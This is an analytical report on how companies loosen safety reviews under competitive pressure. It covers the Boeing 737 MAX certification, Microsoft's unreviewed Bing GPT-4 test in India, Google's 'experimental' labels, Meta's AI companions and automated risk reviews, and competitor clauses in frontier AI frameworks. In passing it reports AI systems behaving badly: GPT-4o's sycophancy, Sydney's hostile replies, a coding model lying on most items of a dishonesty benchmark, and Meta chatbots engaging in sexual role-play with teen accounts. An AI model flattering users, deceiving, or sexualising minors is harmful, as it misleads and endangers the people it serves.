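A more worrying detail in the memo is that Altman wanted "better use of user signals," according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. User ratings were one of the signals that had probably made GPT-4o sycophantic in April. OpenAI may have learned to use them safely, and it says it now tests for sycophancy before launch. Still, the public evidence shows only that a rival changed OpenAI's priorities and perhaps its launch date, not that anyone shortened or skipped a safety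 test for GPT-5.2.

### Faster or weaker?

To judge whether a quicker test is also a weaker one, an outsider would need several facts that companies seldom publish:

- **The tests that disappeared.** A list of every test for the old model and the new one would reveal whether automation replaced the slow tests or the company just dropped them.
- **The version tested.** If engineers changed the model after testing, the company should say what they changed and which tests they repeated.
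- **The chance of catching a problem.** This depends on how many attempts testers made, how skilled they were, and whether they tried long conversations as well as single questions.
- **The time left after the results.** A two-day test with three weeks for repairs can protect users better than a three-week test that ends the night before launch.
- **The launches that changed.** OpenAI's decision to shelve a model in 2026 after disappointing alignment tests is useful evidence that its results can still stop a release.

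A company could answer much of the question by giving the same model to two teams, one using the old six-month process and the other using the new one, and comparing the serious problems they found. If the old process found 20 and the new one found 19 of them in a week, the company would have a strong case that its testing had become faster without becoming less thorough. If the new one found only 12, launching earlier would mean leaving eight serious problems undetected.

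## Sending a launch through a lighter review

A company can avoid a strict review, without changing the standard or cutting the testing time, by classifying the product so that the review does not apply. If the messaging company's product team calls the chatbot's memory an update, the launch can go through the lighter review without the team breaking any rule.

Sending a launch through a lighter review can be harder to notice than lowering the standard. Google's reviewers still evaluated Bard despite its "experiment" label, but a product that gets a lighter review may never reach the people who would have objected. Companies also tend to classify a launch early, when little is known about the risk, and they rely on a description written by the team that wants to launch.

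### A new aircraft certified as an old one

The best-documented example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, drawing in part on inquiries by other bodies that did not always agree with the staff.

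In December 2010, Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines and a promised improvement in fuel efficiency of up to 15%. Boeing was considering an entirely new small aircraft at the time. In January 2011, the head of its commercial aircraft division, James Albaugh, told employees he doubted Boeing would put new engines on the 737 because the business case was hard to make.

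That spring, the chief executive of American Airlines called his counterpart at Boeing, according to a New York Times account that the committee cites. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing changed its plans, and in July American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft and committed to 100 of the re-engined 737s that Boeing now planned to build. An industry analyst estimated that modifying the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

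Modifying the 737 also gave Boeing a different route through certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer making a new version of an approved aircraft can apply to amend the old certificate, and the review concentrates on what has changed. The original 737 certificate dated from 1967.

Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the 737 MAX and the previous 737, and in July 2012 the FAA ruled that the MAX was a "significant product level change." The MAX therefore had to meet current rules, but Boeing could request exceptions, for example where compliance would be impractical.

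One modern rule covered the warnings that pilots receive when something fails. Most airliners newly certified since 1982 have had a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing acknowledged that the 737's older alerts would not comply with the rule. The company planned to argue that the cost of complying was out of proportion to the safety gain, and said it needed help from finance staff with "how to structure our cost story." The FAA granted Boeing an exception.

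### The promise of no simulator training

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines time and money. In December 2011, it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per MAX if the FAA required simulator sessions. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more by January 2017, so the penalty could have reached nearly $400 million.

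Boeing's commercial promise that 737 pilots could move to the MAX without simulator training became a design objective. In 2013, managers rejected an engineer's request for an additional airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing announced in July 2014 that 737 pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA did not provisionally agree until August 2016, when it estimated that pilots could complete the computer-based course in about two hours. The next month, Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their work on that course.

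Flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) put the promise at risk. The MAX had larger engines, and because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher. In some maneuvers, this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which could cause the wings to lose lift. MCAS would respond by moving a surface on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.

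In 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe the MCAS software to regulators. They warned in their minutes that emphasizing it as "a new function" could bring "a greater certification and training impact." They decided to present it as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system. This was technically accurate, since MCAS was part of that system, but it made a powerful new function sound like a small change to an old one. Boeing also did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny.

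Boeing told the House committee that it had not hidden MCAS. It said that employees had repeatedly mentioned the software to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers over several years, and had expressly called it new. Boeing's 2012 list of changes supports part of this defense, because it included MCAS. But regulators and customers could know that MCAS existed without knowing what would happen if it failed.

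### More power and one sensor

FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. But in a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic." At least six internal Boeing documents later recorded the ten-second result. No rule required Boeing to share it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and the committee found no evidence that it had.

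Each MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, but the MCAS software used only one at a time, so one faulty reading could cause it to push the nose down. In December 2015, a Boeing employee asked whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept it.

In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds, because the aircraft needed better handling near a stall to pass certification. The company did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change. He later told committee staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS used a single sensor and could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react.

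Hours after this approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, which had made MCAS more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two actions.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In December, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff.

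By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. Avoiding a $400 million penalty from Southwest was therefore worthwhile only if it raised the chance of such a loss by less than about two percentage points. But the prospect of a huge loss protects a review only if decision-makers know how big the risk is, and Teal did not know the facts he needed to estimate it.

Boeing did stop for some dangers. In May 2017, shortly before the first delivery, it halted all MAX flights because a supplier might have sent defective engine parts. The problem took less than a week to resolve and did not threaten Boeing's promise about training.

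### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA might have caught the problem if its own staff had examined MCAS closely. Instead, it handled much of the work through delegated certification, in which a company's own employees do the regulator's safety checks. Congress allows this because the FAA has limited staff and manufacturers know their products best. The agency was supposed to delegate low-risk or familiar work and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety.

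The US transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. About 45 FAA employees oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing staff authorized to act for the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these staff, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure."

Describing MCAS as an old function made it seem more reasonable to delegate its review, which in turn made the description less likely to be challenged. One of the Boeing employees representing the FAA agreed in 2013 to the plan to play down MCAS's novelty. At least four of these employees knew about the ten-second test and did not report it to the agency. According to the inspector general, the FAA first got a complete picture of how MCAS worked in a review it began in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash.

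A draft of that review found that Boeing's process had complied with the rules, which let the company's employees do much of the checking and did not require them to pass on some of the most important results. The House committee called this evidence that the regulatory system itself was flawed.

Apart from this failure, delegation has a good record. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, a period when manufacturers' employees did most of the certification work in many cases. Aviation authorities around the world use similar programs. This record is evidence that delegation can work for well-understood designs, but it is much weaker evidence that delegation works for a new system that the company has described as an old one.

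Barkett and colleagues compare the FAA's delegation of tasks to Boeing with AI developers that write, run and enforce their own safety tests. The two are similar, but the FAA could take a task back from Boeing. When an AI developer assesses itself under a voluntary framework, no regulator has delegated the job, so there may be nobody with the power to take it back.

### Would a full certification have helped?

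Official inquiries disagree about how much the lighter route mattered. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary asked experts whether applying for a new type certificate would have made the aircraft safer, and reported that all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect," because the amended certificate had allowed Boeing to leave out modern safety features.

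The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that included the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for modified aircraft. It also found that this process worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover how many changes combined or how they affected the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, similarly warned that several simultaneous alerts can make it harder for pilots to work out what to do.

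The panel's account is the most convincing. A new certificate would probably have forced a broader look at the aircraft and its pilots, and might have required the modern warning system. Still, reviewers would have depended on Boeing for much of their information. If the company had kept describing MCAS as a minor extension and had not disclosed the simulator result, they could have missed the danger even in a full certification. The special committee itself recommended more attention to combined changes and to the crew, which is evidence that the narrower review had drawbacks.

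Boeing's conduct looks bad by the test for erosion. A rival's aircraft prompted the choice of route, and the evidence about MCAS became more worrying as the project went on. People responsible for cost and schedule made many of the decisions, and Boeing did not replace the simulator training and pilot information it left out. Modifying the 737 was a normal commercial choice, but safeguards eroded because Boeing treated the consequences of that choice as too small to review properly.

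### A rival with just as much to lose

Airbus was also an incumbent with a reputation and regulators to worry about, so the case is not evidence of how a company responds to an entrant that has little to lose and faces fewer rules. It does show that a company can come under competitive pressure without such an entrant. Boeing came under pressure because an equally established company offered its customers a better product, and those customers were so large that a phone call from one of them could change Boeing's strategy.

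The pressure also lasted for years. Boeing had more than five years between launching the MAX and certifying it, a very long time for a chatbot. An AI company that loses users every week may have a stronger reason to hurry, but a company with plenty of time can still choose a lighter review if it has promised customers something a stricter review might prevent.

### Bing's test in India

Relabeling an AI product is much easier than changing an aircraft's certificate. A developer can call the product a test, an experiment or a new mode of an existing model, and release it to real users the same day.

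Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. According to Microsoft, the two companies defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Microsoft said they used this process for GPT-4, the model behind a new version of its Bing search engine.

However, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. The claim comes from a New Yorker investigation based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, which Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarized in April 2026. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely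 ignored."

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. The statement that GPT-4 went through the joint process could still be true if the board reviewed the model after the tests and before the wider launch. A review at that point would not have protected the people in India, who did not know they were using GPT-4.

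The role of competition is unclear. On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a hostile Bing chatbot called Sydney, so at least some public testing had begun before ChatGPT could have alarmed anyone. Microsoft was trying to catch up with Google in search, but no public evidence links the decision to skip the board to a particular move by a rival. The episode therefore provides little evidence that competition eroded Microsoft's safeguards, though it is good evidence that a test can escape a review meant for releases.

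### "Experimental" models and borrowed evaluations

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 under the label "experimental" and did not publish the model's safety documentation until the following month. Until then, people were using the model while outsiders could not check Google's tests. The delay does not prove that Google skipped any tests, but the label did not make the model less useful to someone who wanted to misuse it. A company that owes the public a safety report only once it drops the "experimental" label can choose when that obligation begins.

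The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning problems, concerned a different label. Google updated the mode on February 12, 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its frontier safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance."

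The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that additional evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

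That inference is plausible but unproven. Google's two replies are also compatible, since it could have relied on the old evaluations and run some more. The bigger problem with the first reply is that the framework's promise depends on how much performance improves, not on which model the product is built on. A higher puzzle score doesn't prove that Deep Think was better at helping someone build a weapon, but a jump of that size is a good reason to test whether it was. For a week, the public had only the earlier model's evaluation.

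A developer can also exempt a whole category of product. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in such a model, because it can act on a user's behalf. A company can defend an exemption more easily if it explains it before it has a model that would otherwise exceed the limit.

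Gallagher, one of the critics who raised these disputes, attributes this pattern to competition in general. None of the three cases has internal records like those that explain Boeing's choices, so the cases are stronger evidence that labels can create gaps in a review than of why a company used the labels.

### When a lighter review is the right one

Some products should get a lighter review, because a full review of every small change would leave reviewers less time for the dangerous ones. A limited preview can also uncover faults that staff miss, because real users have stranger and longer conversations than testers do.

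Suppose the messaging company offers its memory feature to 5,000 adults for a month, and each has 20 conversations with the chatbot. A fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations would show up about ten times. If the company launched to 50 million people instead, the same fault would appear about 100,000 times in the first month.

The Indian test seems to have worked this way. The user on the support forum reported that Sydney had said, "you are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the messages were authentic, but they resembled the replies that alarmed users of the new Bing the following February. It is also unclear whether this user was talking to GPT-4. Even so, Microsoft had a public warning of the problem more than two months before it became famous. Such a warning helps only if it reaches someone who can delay the launch, and according to Semafor, the company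 did not initially disclose that it had tested the chatbot in India or what it might have learned there.

Previews are much worse at finding rare or slow harms. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would have a 1% chance of appearing in the messaging company's trial, yet it would occur about 100 times in the first month after a full launch. A month may also be too short to discover that a lonely user is becoming dependent on the chatbot. If the chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon, giving even one user access could be too dangerous.

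A safe preview needs a user limit low enough that the company could find and help anyone the product harmed. The messaging company should leave out teenagers at first and tell users they are taking part in a test. It should also complete the checks for severe harms before the preview starts, however few people it includes.

The preview also needs an end date, when access should stop unless the product has passed a full review. Without one, a company can call a product "experimental" for as long as the label is useful, while the product becomes harder to withdraw as people come to rely on it. If access continued by default, reviewers would have to prove that a popular feature was dangerous in order to stop it.

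The full review should come before any expansion, and someone outside the product team should decide what counts as an expansion. Adding users would count, and so would giving the product more power. Between February and April 2016, MCAS was changed so that it could move the tail much further at low speed. That change should have restarted its review, even though the number of passengers was the same.

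## Taking the decision away from reviewers

A product can go through the right review, against an unchanged standard and with enough time for testing, and still launch over the reviewers' objections. Reviewers' influence depends on who decides and whether that person has to listen to them. Microsoft disbanded a team that raised objections, Meta's chief executive overruled his safety staff, and Meta later gave much of the decision to the teams building the products.

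### How little authority reviewers start with

Many reviewers have little authority to begin with. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed generally could not require changes to a product before launch, so they relied on persuasion. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if that meant getting in the way of a launch. Another worker said product teams were friendly but would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

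Late consultation made this worse, because a reviewer who first sees a product a week before launch can do little except ask for a delay. One interviewee thought most of the anger at ethics reviews would disappear if teams consulted reviewers early.

Some companies also expected ethics staff to justify their proposals financially. An intern at a large technology company worked on a team that wanted to slow down some uses of the company's platform. The team had to show that the company would lose more money without the restrictions than with them, and he never saw strong enough evidence. He also had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff depend on personal relationships, so a reorganization can reduce their influence even if nobody intends it to.

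Ahlawat and colleagues provide a later check, with interviews published in September 2024. By then, some ethics staff had made their work part of the normal release process, with standard documents and reusable tools, but they still lacked authority over products. They did best when they could argue that a regulator required a change or that it would improve the product. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics" because it leaves out problems that fit neither argument. Reviewers at the messaging company could probably get engineers to fix a leak of health information, but they would have more trouble getting them to act on a worry that the chatbot was making lonely teenagers dependent on it.

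The two studies agree, but they share some weaknesses. Both relied mostly on ethics staff, who know more about their own defeats than about managers' reasons for overruling them. The later study also borrowed part of its framework from the earlier one. Neither compared the same company before and after a rival appeared. But Ali and colleagues began their fieldwork in 2022, so much of what they heard probably happened before ChatGPT came out. Reviewers at a company facing a new rival may never have had the authority to stop a launch, so the company would not need to take it away.

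### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team had this kind of informal influence. A separate group, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote the company's rules, and the ethics team helped designers and engineers apply them. A former member told the technology newsletter Platformer that people would read the rules and say, "I don't know how this applies." In 2020, the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

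In October 2022, Microsoft cut one of its responsible AI teams to about seven people. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording of the meeting that followed. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that pressure from chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott was "very very high." They wanted to take OpenAI's latest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed." He said that because of this pressure, much of the team would move to other parts of the company.

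One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, given the harm Microsoft's products had done to society. He said he didn't think he would, because "the pressures remain the same." He also said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, and that more of its work would happen inside product teams. On March 6, 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating their team.

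The recording is unusually direct evidence, because an executive gave speed as the reason for shrinking a team that raised objections. But ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November 2022, so Microsoft was not reacting to its success. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and saw a chance to take business from Google. When it relaunched Bing with AI, it told investors that each percentage point of search market share it gained would bring in $2 billion a year. This corresponds to a bigger prize in the model of two competing firms, though Microsoft was trying to gain market share rather than protect it.

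The October cut is therefore not a clear case of erosion. The motive was competitive, but no particular move by a rival seems to have prompted it. The final elimination came after the race with Google had begun, but it was also part of layoffs of 10,000 people across Microsoft, so cost may have been a factor.

In a 2022 memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, the team warned that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where artists could sell their work. Employees say Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test countries, but Microsoft says it modified the tool in response to the memo. In the memo, the team stressed the possible damage to Microsoft's brand, the kind of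 argument Ahlawat and colleagues found ethics staff using when they had no authority to require changes.

Ethicists and other employees at Microsoft also warned in writing that the technology behind its planned Bing chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking, according to The New York Times' 2023 investigation of Microsoft and Google.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, and Platformer counted three groups still working on AI risks. The company said its total investment in responsible AI was growing, and its formal reviews have since covered thousands of products. Moving ethics staff into product teams can help because they see designs earlier, but they may then report to the manager who wants the launch. Microsoft also no longer had a separate team whose main job was to connect its principles to product design.

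### Meta's AI companions

Meta's safety staff stayed in their jobs and put their objections to its AI companions in writing, but the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly overruled them. AI companions are chatbots that play a character and can act as a friend or romantic partner, and Meta released them in early 2024. Google's reviewers were also overruled, but by their manager, who removed their recommendation to block Bard.

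Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal emails and messages that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained through a child-safety lawsuit against Meta. They became public in January 2026. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of Meta's child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions portrayed as under 18. He did not think this was "advisable or defensible." Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. Staff also objected to chatbots that could have romantic or sexual conversations with real teenagers.

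Zuckerberg accepted some of this. According to a message from February 2024, he thought companions should not have explicit conversations with at least younger teens, and adults should not have romantic interactions with characters under 18. But according to the summary of a meeting on February 20, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. The summary also says the "narrative should be framed around" principles of "choice and non-censorship."

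In March, two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, and that staff were working on romance chatbots that minors could use. One said they had "pushed hard for parental controls," but leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a "Mark decision." Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also thought the approach was unwise. He worried that sexual interactions might become the main way teenagers used the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?"

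Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" documents. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults from creating romantic chatbots with underage personas. The documents do show this, but Stone's reply does not explain the decision on parental controls, and a rule for "younger" users may not cover older teenagers.

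The filing contains no messages written by Zuckerberg, only other people's accounts of what he wanted, and they may have misunderstood him or exaggerated. This also means that safety staff lost an argument about parental controls because of a decision they heard about secondhand, so they had little chance to challenge the reasons for it.

### Fear of rivals or free expression?

The documents Reuters describes contain nothing directly about rivals. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), which drew on interviews with people who had worked on the chatbots, provides better evidence.

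Meta faced competition from the start. Fortune (2023) reported that Zuckerberg announced a group to develop AI "personas" on the same day in February 2023 that Snap announced a chatbot. Startups were offering companions that produced sexual images and dialogue, but Meta initially set strict limits. At the 2023 Defcon hacker conference, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was more boring than its rivals' and far less likely to misbehave.

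Meta had done well on a safety test, but product managers told staff Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta then loosened its rules and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. In autumn 2024, Zuckerberg complained that managers were too slow to make the chatbots more humanlike and asked why they needed such strict limits. Employees recalled him saying, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this."

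The case that a belief in free expression motivated Zuckerberg rests mainly on the February 2024 meeting summary. Allyn and Bond note that Meta also ended its fact-checking program and loosened its hate speech rules in the months before its 2025 overhaul of risk reviews. Its move toward fewer restrictions therefore went beyond chatbots. A belief in free expression could explain why Zuckerberg wanted adults to have racier conversations, but it doesn't explain well the rejection of parental controls, which would have given parents more choice. The summary also refers to a "narrative", which suggests that it may record how Meta planned to present the policy as well as why Zuckerberg wanted it.

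Meta allowed more than its biggest competitors did. The Wall Street Journal found that it was the only one of them to let companions offer a full range of social interaction, including romantic role-play. It apparently did so because it feared missing the next form of social media, as it had missed earlier ones. Fannie Mae, by contrast, had loosened its standards to buy loans that competitors were already buying.

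That fear was probably the main reason Meta loosened its chatbots' limits in 2023. It is less certain that the fear drove the decisions of early 2024. The record closest to those decisions cites free expression, and Zuckerberg's remark about Snapchat and TikTok came months later. The accounts of Defcon and of that remark come from unnamed employees, and Meta denies that Zuckerberg resisted adding safeguards. Whatever his motive, the evidence about risk had not become more reassuring. One employee warned in an internal note that the chatbot would break its rules "within a few prompts," even after a user said they were 13.

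### Outsiders force a reversal

Staff won a partial concession by persisting. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg initially vetoed a plan to limit companions to older teenagers, but agreed in late 2024, after staff had enlisted more senior executives, to bar registered teen accounts from user-created chatbots. Teenagers could still use Meta's own assistant, Meta AI. When the newspaper began testing Meta AI in January 2025, the assistant engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative, but then blocked sexual role-play with Meta AI for minors' accounts.

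In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's guidelines for chatbots had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the guidelines should not have allowed this and that it was changing its policies. Members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg to ask which people or teams had to approve the policy, and how Meta's work on safety measures was related to "time to market."

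The next month, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how Meta and six other companies protected children who used chatbots as companions. According to Fortune (2026), this pressure led Meta to introduce parental controls and then, in January 2026, to suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. Meta said the suspension would last until it had built a new version. It had announced the parental controls in October 2025, about 19 months after staff wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected them. By then, more than 70% of American teenagers had used AI companions, according to a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media cited in Fortune (2026).

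New Mexico won its case, but the result is weaker evidence about the chatbot decisions than it may seem. The jury considered whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms in general, according to the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In March 2026, it found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance. His finding on sexualized chatbots relies on an expert's testimony about how adults and teenagers can misuse them and does not address whether Zuckerberg overruled his staff.

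In August 2026, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and restricted how its chatbots can interact with children. The Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts the total at $942 million and Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion. At that rate, Meta could earn back the total in about six days. Meta said it would appeal.

The chatbot restrictions apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). The judge did not restrict features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, partly because rivals use them too and restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle claims by other states, subject to court approval. Torrez said in *Meta’s $18 billion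 settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) that the deal lacks New Mexico's direct ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors.

In principle, a chief executive has more reason than a product manager to worry about lawsuits. But the New Mexico penalties cover far more than chatbots and are still small next to Meta's profits. Even if Zuckerberg had foreseen them in 2024, they might not have outweighed his fear of missing the next TikTok.

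### Giving the decision to product teams

The companion dispute reached Zuckerberg because employees looked at a product and objected. Meta's 2025 plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments makes such an objection less likely, because after a product team submits a questionnaire, software usually generates an instant list of risks and requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or where the team wants more feedback, but product teams now decide whether to request a human review.

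Automated approval could go wrong with the messaging company's memory feature. If the questionnaire asks whether the feature collects new data, the team can truthfully answer no, because the feature reuses old conversations. The software might then approve it without anyone considering how a teenager would feel if the chatbot brought up a painful secret six months later. A human reviewer might also miss this problem, but she could ask questions that aren't on the form.

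Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks." He pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argues that assessors need to understand who will use a product and whom it will affect, as well as how the technology works.

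Meta says that it automates only low-risk decisions and audits the results. But much of the information used to judge whether a project is low-risk comes from the team that wants to launch it. If the team misses a risk, it may also see no reason to ask for a human review.

An audit can catch some of these mistakes, but only after launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software decides 18,000 reviews a year and wrongly approves 1% of them, or 180 products. If auditors check a random 5% of the decisions, they will see about nine of the 180. The other 171 will stay on the market unless the auditors use those nine to find similar cases. The software could still be an improvement if human reviewers would have wrongly approved 2%. It might well be more consistent than they are on routine questions, such as whether a feature follows a known rule on deleting data.

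In October 2025, Meta went further and laid off more than 100 people who worked on risk review, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which cites The New York Times. Michel Protti, who runs the review program, told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes." He wrote that the company no longer needed as many roles in some areas, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. Meta said people would still review products with high or novel risks. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* adds that the affected teams seem to have been responsible for complying with Meta's 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission.

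The cuts are a reasonable saving if software has replaced only routine paperwork, but more worrying if the remaining reviewers have too little time to audit automated decisions or handle difficult cases. Meta has not published the workload figures that would help outsiders tell which is the case.

By March 2026, Meta had expanded the system beyond privacy to cover safety and security across the company. The system now scans product proposals and code during development, so it can flag some problems much earlier than a reviewer who sees a finished product. Protti wrote that the goal was to make manual processes "the fallback — not the default." He said the program had led to "dramatically better outcomes," but he gave no error rates and did not mention youth risk.

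## Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

The public learned from leaks and lawsuits how Google and Meta had loosened their launch reviews. Several large AI developers have been more open. Their frontier safety frameworks contain competitor clauses, which set out when they might loosen their safeguards because of a rival. The companies reason that once a rival has released a dangerous model, their own safeguards no longer prevent much harm.

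### Risk compared with what?

That reasoning relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an amateur has a 1% chance of making a biological weapon with a search engine, 3% with the best chatbot on the market and 3.5% with a new one. The new chatbot adds 2.5 percentage points over the search engine, but only half a point over the existing chatbot. Its developer could call that half point a small addition, although the amateur's chances are three and a half times what they were before chatbots.

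In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues accept that marginal risk is often a sensible measure and easier to estimate than total risk. They object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, whereas a competitor clause lets a company compare itself with a less safe one. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

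By October 2025, at least six companies had referred to this kind of comparison in their frameworks. The table gives their wording and Anthropic's 2026 revision. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are the October 2025 texts.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: nothing about rivals' safeguards | April 2025: if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements" |
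| Anthropic | October 2024: a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | February 2026: in one scenario, delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025: adopting its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | September 2025: may adjust security if a model is no more capable than public ones "that have weaker security" |
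| Meta | No earlier framework | February 2025: a model is critical only if the threat "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft | No earlier framework | February 2025: counts uplift "over and above currently available tools and information" |
| Amazon | No earlier framework | February 2025: counts uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |

Google narrowed its wording in September 2025. The remaining clause concerned security (protecting the model from theft). Google still argued that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

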